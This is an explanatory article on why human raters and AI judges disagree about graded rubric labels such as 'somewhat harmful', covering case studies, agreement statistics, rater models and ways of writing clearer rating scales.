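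Vague quantities caused larger gaps between the judges and the human raters than absolutes did. For essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, the grammar levels differed only in whether errors appeared "throughout" or were "many", "some", "minimal" or "few or no". Jev and the three language models graded grammar between one and two levels lower than the human raters on average. On one essay, both human raters chose level 2, "many" errors, and all the judges chose level 1. Gemini's explanation was that nearly every clause contained a mistake, which it matched to "throughout". The average gap was only about half a level for cohesion, where the level descriptions name things a reader can look for, such as transitional phrases.

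A likely reason is that the human raters had trained on essays by learners of this age, so they knew how many errors were usual. The judges' rubric didn't include this information, and its description of the top level as "native-like facility" may have led them to compare the essays with native writing. The judges also differed from human raters on chatbot conversations. When asked whether a chatbot discussed topics in depth, with the options "No", "Somewhat" and "Yes", the judges matched the human label on 4% of conversations, while individual human raters matched the other raters' average on 58%. The human raters may have judged depth by what they expected from a chatbot.

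Rao and Callison-Burch arrived at these explanations after looking at the errors, and they name other possibilities, including a general tendency of AI judges to avoid top grades. The judges also worked from the researchers' versions of the rubrics, while the human raters had the original instructions, which may have included some of the missing conventions.

### One exam answer, three grades

Under an official regulation, examiners grade Thai bar exam essays on whether the final answer is right and how good the reasoning is. For a right answer, "unusable" reasoning earns 0 to 1 points, "acceptable" reasoning 5 to 6, "good" reasoning 7 to 8 and "very good" reasoning 9 to 10. The regulation gives no criteria for telling these levels of reasoning apart.

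Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three qualified examiners and 26 AI judges grade the same 15 answers. Everyone received the question, the regulation, the official answer and the candidate's answer. On most answers the grades were close. On three answers to one question, they weren't:

| Grader | Answer C1 | Answer C2 | Answer C3 |
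|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |

All three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that the official answer treats as decisive. On C1, examiner A called the reasoning "unusable", B and C called it "good", and the three AI judges called it "acceptable". All three AI judges named the missing section in their explanations. The graders disagreed about which word fitted the answer, although they agreed on the facts of it.

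Examiner A seems to apply a different criterion from B and C. A doesn't count reasoning that omits the decisive section as support for the answer, while B and C treat it as an incomplete version of the right argument. General strictness doesn't explain the gap. A graded the disputed answers more than 5 points lower than the others did, but was only slightly stricter on the other 12, averaging 5.5 compared with 6.25 for B and 6.1 for C.

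None of the 26 AI judges consistently graded the disputed answers as A did, and 22 of them gave these answers an average of 5 or more. Akarajaradwong and colleagues say the judges converged on the majority reading. That description fits C2, where two of the three leading judges gave the same 7 as B and C, but it overstates their agreement with the majority on C1, where all three chose a category that no examiner had chosen.

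The leading judges' grades were also highly repeatable, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.88 and 0.998 when each judge graded the 15 answers three times. The three judges agreed with one another far more than the examiners did, with an alpha of 0.77 against 0.36, but without the disputed answers the figures were 0.79 and 0.73. The AI judges' higher agreement came almost entirely from sharing a view on a point that the regulation leaves open, and their agreement is not evidence that the view is right.

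A judge can also be consistent but uninformative by using very few of the available scores. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the smaller judges and the model that gave the same number for four weak words in Tabach's experiment, scored each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. Its explanations were coherent, but it used the 0-to-10 scale almost as pass or fail.

This study had only three examiners and 15 answers, three of them disputed, so it can't show how common such disagreements are. Examiner A's reading might be rare among other examiners. The study does show that people and AI judges can be given the same documents and still understand "good" differently.

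### Is a single reading a problem?

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues that such results are dangerous because they look tidy. Its starting point is that a word like "harmful" is unclear in two ways. The word is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, among others. It is also vague, because even someone who has settled on emotional harm will meet cases that may or may not be bad enough to count. Ambiguity leads to criterion differences between raters, and vagueness leads to threshold differences.

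An AI judge that has to return a label must decide what a graded word means and whether a borderline output fits it. The label then looks like a plain application of the rubric, although it depends on a choice on which reasonable people would differ, and it doesn't show that the output was borderline. Better definitions reduce ambiguity but leave vagueness, since a judge with a clear definition of "harmful content" still has to apply it to content that is only just harmful, or only just not.

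Human raters make such choices too, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a language model applies its choice to far more cases, that people tend to treat its output as final, and that institutions which interpret rules usually have known decision-makers and ways to appeal. They also argue that agreement among judges does not solve the problem. In a test by He and colleagues, a panel of AI judges applied principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how its models should behave. The judges disagreed on 85% of scenarios about what benefits humanity, and He and colleagues proposed refining the rules until the disagreement went away. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see the disagreement as a sign that the rule contains an open moral question, which they think would be harder to notice if the panel agreed.

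The case for a single reading is that people can examine and change it. A panel of people may hold dozens of unstated readings, which vary with who is working that day. With a repeatable judge, a developer can map the judge's reading using test cases, compare it with human labels, and adjust it. For example, when Rao and Callison-Burch raised every grade from Jev and the language models on the learner essays by one level, the share that exactly matched the human labels rose from 13–30% to 47–60%. The two human raters matched each other 51% of the time. The researchers picked the adjustment using the same essays, so the adjusted figures are somewhat inflated, but most of the disagreement was clearly of a kind that a simple correction can reduce.

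A correction that works on one dataset can fail on another. The same researchers had AI judges grade how engaging chatbot replies were in two datasets, using identical rubric text. Raising the judges' grades by one level greatly improved the match with human labels in one dataset but worsened it in the other, where human raters had given the top level less often. A developer therefore needs human labels for each kind of material and has to keep checking the judge against them.

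No adjustment could also have made an AI judge match the Thai examiners, because the examiners disagreed with one another. Someone with authority over the exam has to decide whether a missing citation makes reasoning "unusable". Inspection helps only if it brings such questions to the people who can answer them. Dave Willner, whose work Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite, describes a content-moderation system built for this purpose. It runs the judge with several paraphrases of the same policy. When the verdicts differ, it sends the case to the people who write the policy, because the text may need to change.

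This method detects readings that change with the wording, but it misses a judge that settles on the same debatable reading under every paraphrase, the case that most worries Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The three leading judges gave answer C1 scores of 5.5, 6 and 5.5, which are too close to suggest a dispute. Their written explanations named the missing section, but only a reader who knew that examiners disagree about it would see that there was anything to decide.

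## Measuring the disagreement and finding its cause

Five steps usually show whether raters disagree because of different thresholds, different criteria or instability:

1. Have several raters label the same outputs without conferring, and choose outputs from the whole range of harm.
2. Give each rater some of the outputs a second time.
3. Compute how well the raters agree on the labels and, separately, on the order of the outputs.
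4. Tabulate which label each rater gave when another rater gave a different one.
5. Interview the raters, or model the rules they follow, to explain what the numbers can't.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Raters order the outputs alike, but one keeps giving higher labels | Different thresholds |
| Each rater repeats their own labels, but they order the outputs differently | Different criteria |
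| A rater's second label often differs from the first | Instability |

These causes often occur together. Instability is worth checking first, because random slips also change the order and can look like a criterion difference.

### Four figures for the same two raters

Rater A labeled the four outputs in the earlier example 0, 1, 2 and 3, and rater B labeled them 0, 0, 1 and 2. They agree on one output in four, so exact agreement is 25%.

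Cohen's kappa corrects this for luck. It compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with $P_e$, the agreement that would occur if both raters handed out their labels at random in their usual proportions:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A used each label a quarter of the time. B used 0 half the time, 1 and 2 a quarter of the time each, and 3 never. The probability of a match by chance is therefore 0.25 × 0.5 for label 0, 0.25 × 0.25 for each of labels 1 and 2, and 0 for label 3. These add up to 0.25, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0, even though A and B order the outputs almost identically.

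Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The quadratic version uses the squared distance between labels. For the four outputs these squares are 0, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. Pairing each of A's labels with each of B's, as chance would, gives 16 pairs with a mean of 2.5:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{0.75}{2.5} = 0.70$$

Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the labels. A's ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4. B's are 1.5, 1.5, 3 and 4, because B's two lowest labels are tied. The correlation between these ranks is about 0.95, and the tie is the only reason it isn't 1.

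| Measure | A and B | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 25% | Luck, and how far apart the labels are |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | How far apart the labels are |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.70 | Whether the raters disagree about order or only about thresholds |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.95 | Any difference in strictness that keeps the order |

Suppose a third rater, C, labels the outputs 1, 0, 3 and 3. C's weighted kappa with A is 0.75, slightly higher than B's. But C reverses A's order for the two mildest outputs, and C's Spearman correlation with A is only 0.74. Comparing the two figures is more useful than reading either alone. A rank correlation well above weighted kappa suggests that the raters use different thresholds, while similar values suggest that they disagree about the order.

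*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared three AI judges' agreement on scores with their rank correlations. Agreement on scores was as low as 0.42 for one metric, and the rank correlations were nearly identical. The researchers concluded that the judges didn't merely use the scale differently, which means that correcting them for strictness would achieve little.

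Three other measures are common, and James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains when each one fits:

- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it allows any number of raters and missing labels.
- Gwet's AC2 also gives partial credit for near misses, but estimates chance agreement in a way that depends less on how common each label is.
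- The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between outputs, and not from raters or random error.

With squared distances, alpha for A and B is 0.70 and AC2 is 0.73. One version of the intraclass correlation measures consistency, ignoring any constant difference between raters, and is 0.90. Another measures absolute agreement, which includes that difference, and is 0.76. The gap is another sign that B gives lower labels than A for the same outputs. Both versions assume that the labels are evenly spaced.

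Four outputs are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge a rater. James recommends reporting a confidence interval with every agreement figure.

### When most labels are the same

Kappa can be low for raters who almost always agree. Suppose two raters label 100 outputs "harmful" or "not harmful", and nearly all of them are harmless:

| | B: harmful | B: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 1 | 2 |
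| A: not harmful | 3 | 94 |

Raters A and B agree on 95 of 100 outputs. But A labels 97 of them "not harmful" and B labels 96, so they would agree on about 93 by chance. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved, and here it is only 0.26. If each had called half the outputs harmful, the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90.

In an extreme case, *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), a review of AI models for geographic data, reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, even though its raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and all 14 for the other. For the second attribute, every score must have been the same, which makes the formula zero divided by zero, so kappa is undefined rather than 0.00.

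Many researchers switch to Gwet's measures when this happens. AC1, the version of AC2 without partial credit, is about 0.95 for the table above. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that "chance" agreement is calculated from an assumed model of how raters would label at random, not observed directly. Replacing kappa with AC1 changes that model, so the new figure measures agreement against a different baseline.

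A and B flagged six outputs between them and agreed on only one. For a developer who needs to find harmful outputs, 0.26 is a better warning than the raw agreement of 0.95. It is safest to publish the raw agreement as well, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does, along with the table of labels. Including more harmful outputs in the test also helps, but agreement on that sample no longer describes agreement on ordinary traffic.

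### Who said what

A table of the labels shows the direction of the disagreements. For A and B on the original four outputs, it looks like this:

| | B: 0 | B: 1 | B: 2 | B: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A: 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three disagreements lie below the diagonal, so A gave the higher label each time, as a stricter rater would. Disagreements on both sides could still come from different thresholds alone, because one rater can start using "somewhat" at a lower level of harm than the other and "extremely" at a higher level. To check whether thresholds are the only difference, we have to compare how the two raters order the outputs.

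The table also shows where on the scale raters disagree. In the geospatial review, the raters' largest disagreements were about how easy the models were to access and deploy. All of them were between levels 2 and 3, and weighted kappa was still 0.912. Discussion resolved them before the main round of rating. The rubric's author can use a cluster like this to identify which two level descriptions to rewrite.

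### Models that estimate strictness

With dozens of raters, comparing every pair becomes unwieldy. Rater models instead estimate the severity of each output and the habits of each rater together. The best known is the many-facet Rasch model. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to hate speech, in a dataset where raters answered ten questions about each comment:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{label } k)}{P(\text{label } k-1)} = \theta_{\text{comment}} - \delta_{\text{question}} - \alpha_{\text{rater}} - \tau_k$$

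Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to get a high label on the question, α is how reluctant the rater is to give high labels, and τ is how hard it is to move from one label to the next. A rater whose α is 1 lower than another's has about 2.7 times the odds of choosing the higher of two neighboring labels, at every step of the scale.

Papers on these models call α the rater's "severity", which can mislead readers because a rater with a high α flags fewer comments as hateful. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), where the labels grade the quality of summaries, a high value does mean a stricter rater.

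Once the model has estimated α, it can remove α's effect from the scores. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), this prevents one system from outranking another only because its judge was more lenient. But the raters must be linked by outputs they have both graded, either directly or through other raters. If rater A grades only one system and rater B only another, we can't tell from the labels whether A is stricter or A's system is worse.

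Sachdeva and Boudol compared nine AI raters with the dataset's human raters. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median person. The comments ranked in nearly the same order whether they were scored from the AI labels alone or from the human labels (Spearman correlation 0.916). So far, the disagreement looks like a difference in thresholds.

The AI raters' strictness varied by question. They were especially likely to call a comment "hate speech" overall, but less likely than their general strictness predicted to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. In 30 of the 90 combinations of rater and question, the ratings differed significantly from what a single level of strictness would predict. The researchers' reading of individual cases suggests that the AI raters took the questions about extreme content more literally and applied the general label more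 broadly.

The model also revealed a problem that doesn't show up in agreement figures. On the question about violence, the AI raters agreed fairly well, with an alpha of 0.758. But the estimated steps between the five labels were out of order, so at least one middle label was never the most likely choice, however hateful the comment. This means the labels didn't work as five levels, and the usual fix is to merge neighboring ones.

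Like Ford and colleagues' adjustment, this Rasch model moves all of a rater's thresholds by the same amount. The graded response model gives each rater separate thresholds *t* and a sharpness *a*, which is how cleanly the rater separates outputs on either side of a threshold. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining AI judges, uses an equation equivalent to this one:

$$P(\text{label } k \text{ or higher}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - t_k)}}$$

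If both raters have a sharpness of 2, A labels the output of severity 6 "very harmful" or higher with probability 0.88, because A's threshold for that label is 5. B's threshold is 7, so B does the same with probability only 0.12. If their sharpness were 0.2, the probabilities would be 0.55 and 0.45, and their labels would be weak evidence of the output's severity. For a four-label scale, the model needs only four numbers per rater (three thresholds and a sharpness), whereas a full table of how a rater uses each label has 16 cells, so the model is practical for small test sets.

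*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that standard versions of these models usually treat a rater's strictness as constant across the things rated and throughout the rating session. A rater who grows more lenient after hours of disturbing material would break this assumption, as would one who is strict only about certain topics.

### Do higher labels mean more severe outputs?

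Rater models also assume that a higher label from any rater indicates a more severe output. Mishra and colleagues developed two measures to test this assumption. Both compare a rater's labels with a reference that marks each output as safe or unsafe.

The "monotonic precision area" measures whether higher labels mean higher severity. It is high if the share of outputs that the reference marks as unsafe rises with each higher label, and lower if that share stays flat or falls. The "weighted recall area" measures whether the rater separates severe cases from mild ones. It is the chance that a random unsafe output gets a higher label than a random safe one, with ties counted as failures. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

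Monotonic precision area can detect unreliable raters that a rank correlation would miss. In simulations, raters who labeled every mild output 0 and gave every serious one a random score from 1 to 4 had rank correlations and weighted recall areas close to those of normal raters, but their monotonic precision area was much lower.

A low value doesn't prove that a rater misjudges severity. In the earlier example, suppose the reference marks the outputs of severity 6 and 8.5 as unsafe. Rater A scores 1 on both measures. Rater B scores 1 on weighted recall area but only 0.5 on monotonic precision area, even though B orders the outputs correctly apart from one tie. Monotonic precision area reaches 1 only if the rater spreads safe outputs over the lower half of the scale and unsafe ones over the upper half, and B never uses the top label. Mishra and colleagues list unused labels as one possible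 cause of a low value.

They applied the measures to the AI-generated images from Rastogi and colleagues' study, combining each demographic group's ratings into its most common label. The groups that scored lowest depended on the reference:

| Reference | Lowest on monotonic precision area | Weighted recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Experts following guidelines | Latinx and East Asian groups | Similar to other groups |
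| The other crowd raters | Black groups | Black groups lowest again |

For example, when sexual images were compared against the expert reference, Latinx raters scored 0.34 on monotonic precision area and White raters scored 0.45, but their weighted recall areas were 0.62 and 0.64. Latinx raters separated unsafe images from safe ones almost as well as White raters did, but their use of the finer steps on the rating scale matched the experts' judgments less closely.

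The two comparisons used the same labels from the Black groups and differed only in the reference. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd as a whole misses distinctions that historically marginalized groups perceive, and that the experts' guidelines may cover them. They didn't test this explanation, but the result still shows that a low score means a mismatch with the chosen reference, which may not be the rater's error.

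The same problem arises in a second dataset of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity. When other raters were the reference, monotonic precision area was lower for groups who considered religion important and for LGBTQ+ groups. Groups aged 18 to 24 scored highest when the researchers combined the two measures. These young raters may have known the slang best, because the comments came from websites popular with their age group.

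Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups. They recommend inspecting the outputs behind a low score, and also auditing the reference if both measures are low. They do suggest selecting the highest-scoring raters within every group, which keeps each group on the panel but could still remove the members who disagree most with the reference.

### Rating the same thing twice

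Raters can also contradict themselves, which none of these comparisons measures. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such contradictions in PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, and *PluriHarms* (2026), where people in the US rated the harmfulness of prompts. They found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a difference of 15 points or more on the roughly 100-point scales as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

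Some of these differences were reasonable. The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 people's ratings of seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt asked for something worse. In the three pairs that made the same request in different words, about 29% of the differences were above 15 points. In PRISM, only 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had exactly the same prompt, reply and model. A check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs found 55% inconsistent. People do contradict themselves, but the rate depends heavily on which pairs count as equivalent.

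Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether dropping the more inconsistent raters changes the majority harm labels of the 150 PluriHarms prompts. They split the raters at the median for consistency, drew panels of five, and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of consistent raters flipped the label for 17 prompts (about 11%), and panels of inconsistent raters flipped it for 11. The paper reports that dropping the inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of the labels, but that figure appears to combine the two counts. Some labels would also flip by chance because the panels are small.

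The inconsistency measure behind this result compared how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied across random prompts. It didn't test whether raters gave the same prompt the same score twice. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt 90 therefore looks consistent, while one who carefully separates mild self-harm prompts from severe ones looks inconsistent. The consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so dropping the other raters made the panel stricter and perhaps also more consistent. The researchers don't settle whether such filtering improves reward models.

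These rates don't apply directly to graded words. If four labels each covered 25 points of a 100-point scale, many 15-point changes would stay within one label, while a 2-point change across a boundary would change the label. The relevant measures for a graded scale are how often a repeated output gets a different label and how far the label moves. A rater who wavers between two adjacent labels may consider both acceptable, and evaluators can record this by letting raters select more than one.

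For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5% to 8% of their outputs a second time, with at least 20 others in between so that the rater doesn't remember the first answer. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. At 5%, a rater would have to label 300 outputs to produce 15 repeats, so smaller projects need to repeat a larger share.

Testing an AI judge's consistency also requires reworded prompts, because the judge may give identical answers to identical text. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests judges with typos, extra line breaks and paraphrases. It fits a graded response model with separate thresholds for each version, which shows whether a change that keeps the prompt's meaning still moves the judge's boundaries between ratings.

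Repeat tests can't identify a rater who consistently reads a word differently from other raters. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

### Inferring a rater's rules

To find differences in raters' criteria, a developer can interview raters about outputs they rank differently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters. But explanations take time to collect, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, instead infer each rater's unstated rules from the labels alone.

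One method starts with a list of concepts that might matter for safety, such as ammunition or drugs. An AI model marks which concepts appear in each text, without deciding whether they are harmful. The method then fits a separate simple model to each rater's "safe" and "unsafe" labels. This model is either a set of rules, such as "unsafe if the text contains both X and Y", or a set of weights, one for each concept. Comparing two raters' models shows which concepts matter to one rater but not the other.

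The researchers first tried this on raters whose rules they knew. They told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe when it played "Alice" and drugs as safe when it played "Bob". The concepts unique to Alice's model were all about drugs, and those unique to Bob's were all about weapons. On ordinary safety labels from five AI raters, the models predicted 71% to 83% of new labels correctly, so they miss a good part of what raters do.

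The team then studied DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of a chatbot's replies in 350 conversations. They compared each person's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels, and found three kinds of difference:

- Some people called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely.
- Some counted it as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user.
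- Some objected to follow-up questions that invited the user to keep discussing a harmful topic.

Raters who judged the user's message had misunderstood the task, and clearer instructions could fix that. The other two groups held defensible views on points the safety policy left open, such as whether deflecting is good enough.

Two raters' rules can differ simply because their thresholds do. A stricter rater will object to milder things, and the fitted model may list these as extra concepts. Strictness is a plausible explanation if only one of the raters has extra rules, but if each has rules that the other lacks, as Alice and Bob did, they are probably applying different criteria.

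So far the method handles only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". A team with graded labels could fit one model to "somewhat harmful or worse" and another to "very harmful or worse", though Oesterling and colleagues haven't tested this. The models show what raters disagree about, but not why. If a rater's model contains a rule against changing the subject, an interviewer can ask whether the rater considers changing the subject harmful in itself or expects it to encourage the user.

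## Writing the scale: level descriptions, examples and number of levels

A developer who knows that raters disagree about whether changing the subject is a safe reply can either state the answer in the rubric or let each rater decide. This choice comes before the wording of the level descriptions, because a precise description of "somewhat harmful" is useful only if raters are supposed to follow it.

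### One stated standard or each rater's own view

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. A prescriptive rubric sets one standard, which raters apply even if they disagree with it. With a descriptive rubric, raters give their own view, so the labels are like survey answers.

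Under a prescriptive rubric, if two raters label the same output differently, either a rater made a mistake or the guidelines are unclear, and the developer can correct either problem. Under a descriptive rubric, the difference may mean that people hold different views, which is what the developer wanted to learn. A team that trains a model to enforce a content policy needs prescriptive labels. Facebook's moderators, for example, worked from about 300 pages of guidelines. To learn which replies offend which users, a team needs descriptive labels and many more raters. Röttger and colleagues mention a toxicity study that recruited 641 people to label only 15 texts.

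A rubric with only the question "How harmful is this?" works poorly both for applying the developer's standard and for collecting raters' own opinions, because nobody can tell afterwards which raters guessed at the standard and which gave their own opinion.

The researchers tested the difference by having three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

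| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't raise agreement. Annotators who received it seem to have used their own judgment, since they disagreed about much the same posts as the annotators who gave their personal view. A one-line definition of "somewhat harmful" may therefore do little to raise agreement. However, the labels in this experiment weren't graded. The experiment also tested the detailed guidelines only as a whole, so it doesn't show which part of them raised agreement.

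*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters using a prescriptive rubric also record the guideline behind each label. If one rater gives a reply a 1, another gives it a 2, and they cite different guidelines, the developer knows which two passages to reconcile.

### When agreement is the aim

Detailed guidelines can produce agreement on categories that make no sense to anyone else. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how UCLA researchers sorted television shows by type of violence and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll recommend relying on what people already understand by a vague word, and expecting some disagreement, rather than trying to define it exhaustively.

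This is good advice for descriptive labels, which should reflect what the public thinks. It is weaker when an organization has a rule to apply. If raters each use their own idea of harm, a company can't learn from them how many of its model's replies break its safety policy. The purpose of the rubric is to make raters agree on the company's idea of harm.

Even then, agreement doesn't show that the rule is good. If the policy exists to prevent injuries, someone should check whether the replies at higher levels are more dangerous. A scale that put a comic fall on the same level as a gunfight would fail that check, however well the raters agreed.

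### Choosing examples that people read alike

Psychologists had a method for finding good anchors long before AI judges existed. In 1963 Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall described how to build what became known as behaviourally anchored rating scales, using the work of hospital nurses. The method goes roughly like this:

1. People who know the job list the qualities to rate and write examples of good, acceptable and poor behaviour for each.
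2. A second group receives the examples in mixed order and assigns each one to a quality. The developers drop examples that don't return to the quality they came from.
3. Judges give each remaining example a position on the scale. The developers drop examples whose positions vary widely and print the rest beside the scale at their average positions.

Step 2 removes examples that people assign to different criteria, and step 3 removes examples that people rate at different levels on the scale. A developer of a harm rubric can apply both steps to model replies. If half of the raters call an example "somewhat harmful" and half call it "very harmful", the example will not clarify either label unless the rubric explains which label is right and why.

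In 1975 Donald Schwab, Herbert Heneman and Thomas DeCotiis reviewed the research on anchored scales and found little support for the claim that they made ratings less lenient or more reliable than simpler formats did. In 1980 Frank Landy and James Farr reached a similar conclusion about rating formats in general and proposed a moratorium on research into them. These findings may not fully apply to harm ratings, because job ratings have problems that harm ratings lack, such as a supervisor's wish to stay on good terms with staff. They are still a reason to test an anchored scale against a plain one before adopting it.

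### Correcting for thresholds with shared examples

Anchoring vignettes correct for differences in raters' thresholds after the ratings are collected, without trying to change the thresholds themselves. Gary King and colleagues introduced them in 2004 for surveys that compare countries. Respondents in China reported having more say in getting their government to act than respondents in Mexico did. Everyone also rated the same short stories about fictional people with more or less political influence. When the researchers compared each person's answer about themselves with that person's ratings of the stories, the order of the two countries reversed.

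For harm grading, the stories would be reference replies that every rater labels. Take raters A and B from the earlier example, with thresholds at 2, 5 and 8 for A and at 4, 7 and 9 for B. Suppose the reference replies have severities of 3 and 6. A labels them 1 and 2, and B labels them 0 and 1. Each label for a new reply then becomes a position relative to the rater's own labels for the references:

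| Severity of the new reply | A's label | B's label | A's position | B's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 0 | Level with the milder | Level with the milder |
| 5.5 | 2 | 1 | Level with the worse | Level with the worse |
| 8.5 | 3 | 2 | Above both | Above both |
| 4.5 | 1 | 1 | Level with the milder | Level with the worse |

The correction removes three disagreements but creates one in the last row. Two references are too few to locate a threshold precisely. More references, or a statistical model that estimates each threshold, would reduce such errors but would require extra labels from every rater.

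The method also assumes that all raters see a given reference as equally severe, and that each rater uses the same thresholds for references as for everything else. In 2011, Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested the equivalent assumptions on older people in England who rated their own cognitive and physical functioning, and their main tests rejected both. Vignettes also can't repair criterion differences. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports this limit in AI judges of essays, where anchored calibration removed the judges' overall strictness but not the disagreements specific to each judge.

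### Rewriting "somewhat harmful"

A developer can rewrite a vague level by replacing an adverb such as "somewhat" with a condition that raters can check. For example, on a scale for physical harm from health and fitness advice, raters could imagine healthy adults who do exactly what the reply recommends, then choose the worst outcome they would expect for at least 1 in 100 of those adults.

| Level | Original name | New description |
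|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not harmful | Discomfort at most |
| 1 | Somewhat harmful | An injury or illness that heals without treatment by a doctor or nurse |
| 2 | Very harmful | An injury or illness that needs such treatment but leaves no permanent damage |
| 3 | Extremely harmful | Permanent damage or death |

Level 1 then gets one example from inside the level and one close to each of its boundaries, all from replies to a new runner:

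- **Inside level 1:** "Wear new shoes without socks on long runs." This causes blisters, which heal by themselves.
- **Just below, so level 0:** "Take a very cold shower after every run." This is unpleasant but does no injury.
- **Just above, so level 2:** "If you twist your ankle and it swells, keep running on it." This can turn a minor sprain into an injury that needs treatment.

The boundary examples probably help more than the central one, because raters mostly disagree by one level. The figure of 1 in 100 clarifies "could cause an injury", which is itself vague. In Wintle and colleagues' study of probability words, printing a numerical range next to a word brought readers' interpretations much closer to its official meaning.

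Raters no longer have to decide how much harm counts as "somewhat", but they do have to predict what will happen to a runner with a swollen ankle, and they may disagree. This is an improvement because a developer can ask a doctor what the likely outcome is. The scale now covers only physical harm to someone who follows advice, so insults and instructions for hurting others each need a separate scale.

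Level descriptions should help more if they name something visible in the reply, as Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of AI judges suggests. The written scale should also state any conventions that raters share.

### A medical rubric with sample advice

Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, uses a similar scale for replies to patients. It grades the harm that would follow if the patient acted on the reply, from 0 to 5, in six categories of risky language, each with its own sample advice. For treatment instructions, trying a saline rinse is level 1, starting a blood pressure medication without a doctor's confirmation is level 3, and "stop your insulin" is level 5. Judges may use levels 2 and 4 for replies that fall between these examples, although the full rubric also describes those levels for several categories. A reply's overall risk is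 its highest level in any category, because the levels are ordinal and can't meaningfully be added.

Three AI judges graded 1,200 replies. A judge decided for each category whether that kind of language was present and, if so, how severe it was. Krippendorff's alpha varied widely:

| Category | Is it present? | How severe is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Urgency of seeking care | 0.64 | 0.66 |
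| Drugs not to combine | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Treatment instructions | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Overconfident claims | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| High-risk medications | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The two columns are nearly the same. An absent category counts as severity 0, so much of the disagreement about severity is probably disagreement about whether the category applies. Better descriptions of levels 1 to 5 wouldn't reduce that disagreement.

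Doshi's explanation is that the last two categories require clinical judgment, while the others have clear verbal cues. But the rubric gives judges lists of high-risk drugs and hedging words, which are very clear verbal cues. The difficulty may lie in the exceptions. A high-risk drug counts only if the reply tells the patient to do something with it, not if it appears as background information, and judges may draw that line differently. Doshi didn't test the level names without the anchors and hadn't yet compared the judges with clinicians, so the study can't show how much the anchors helped or whether the labels are right.

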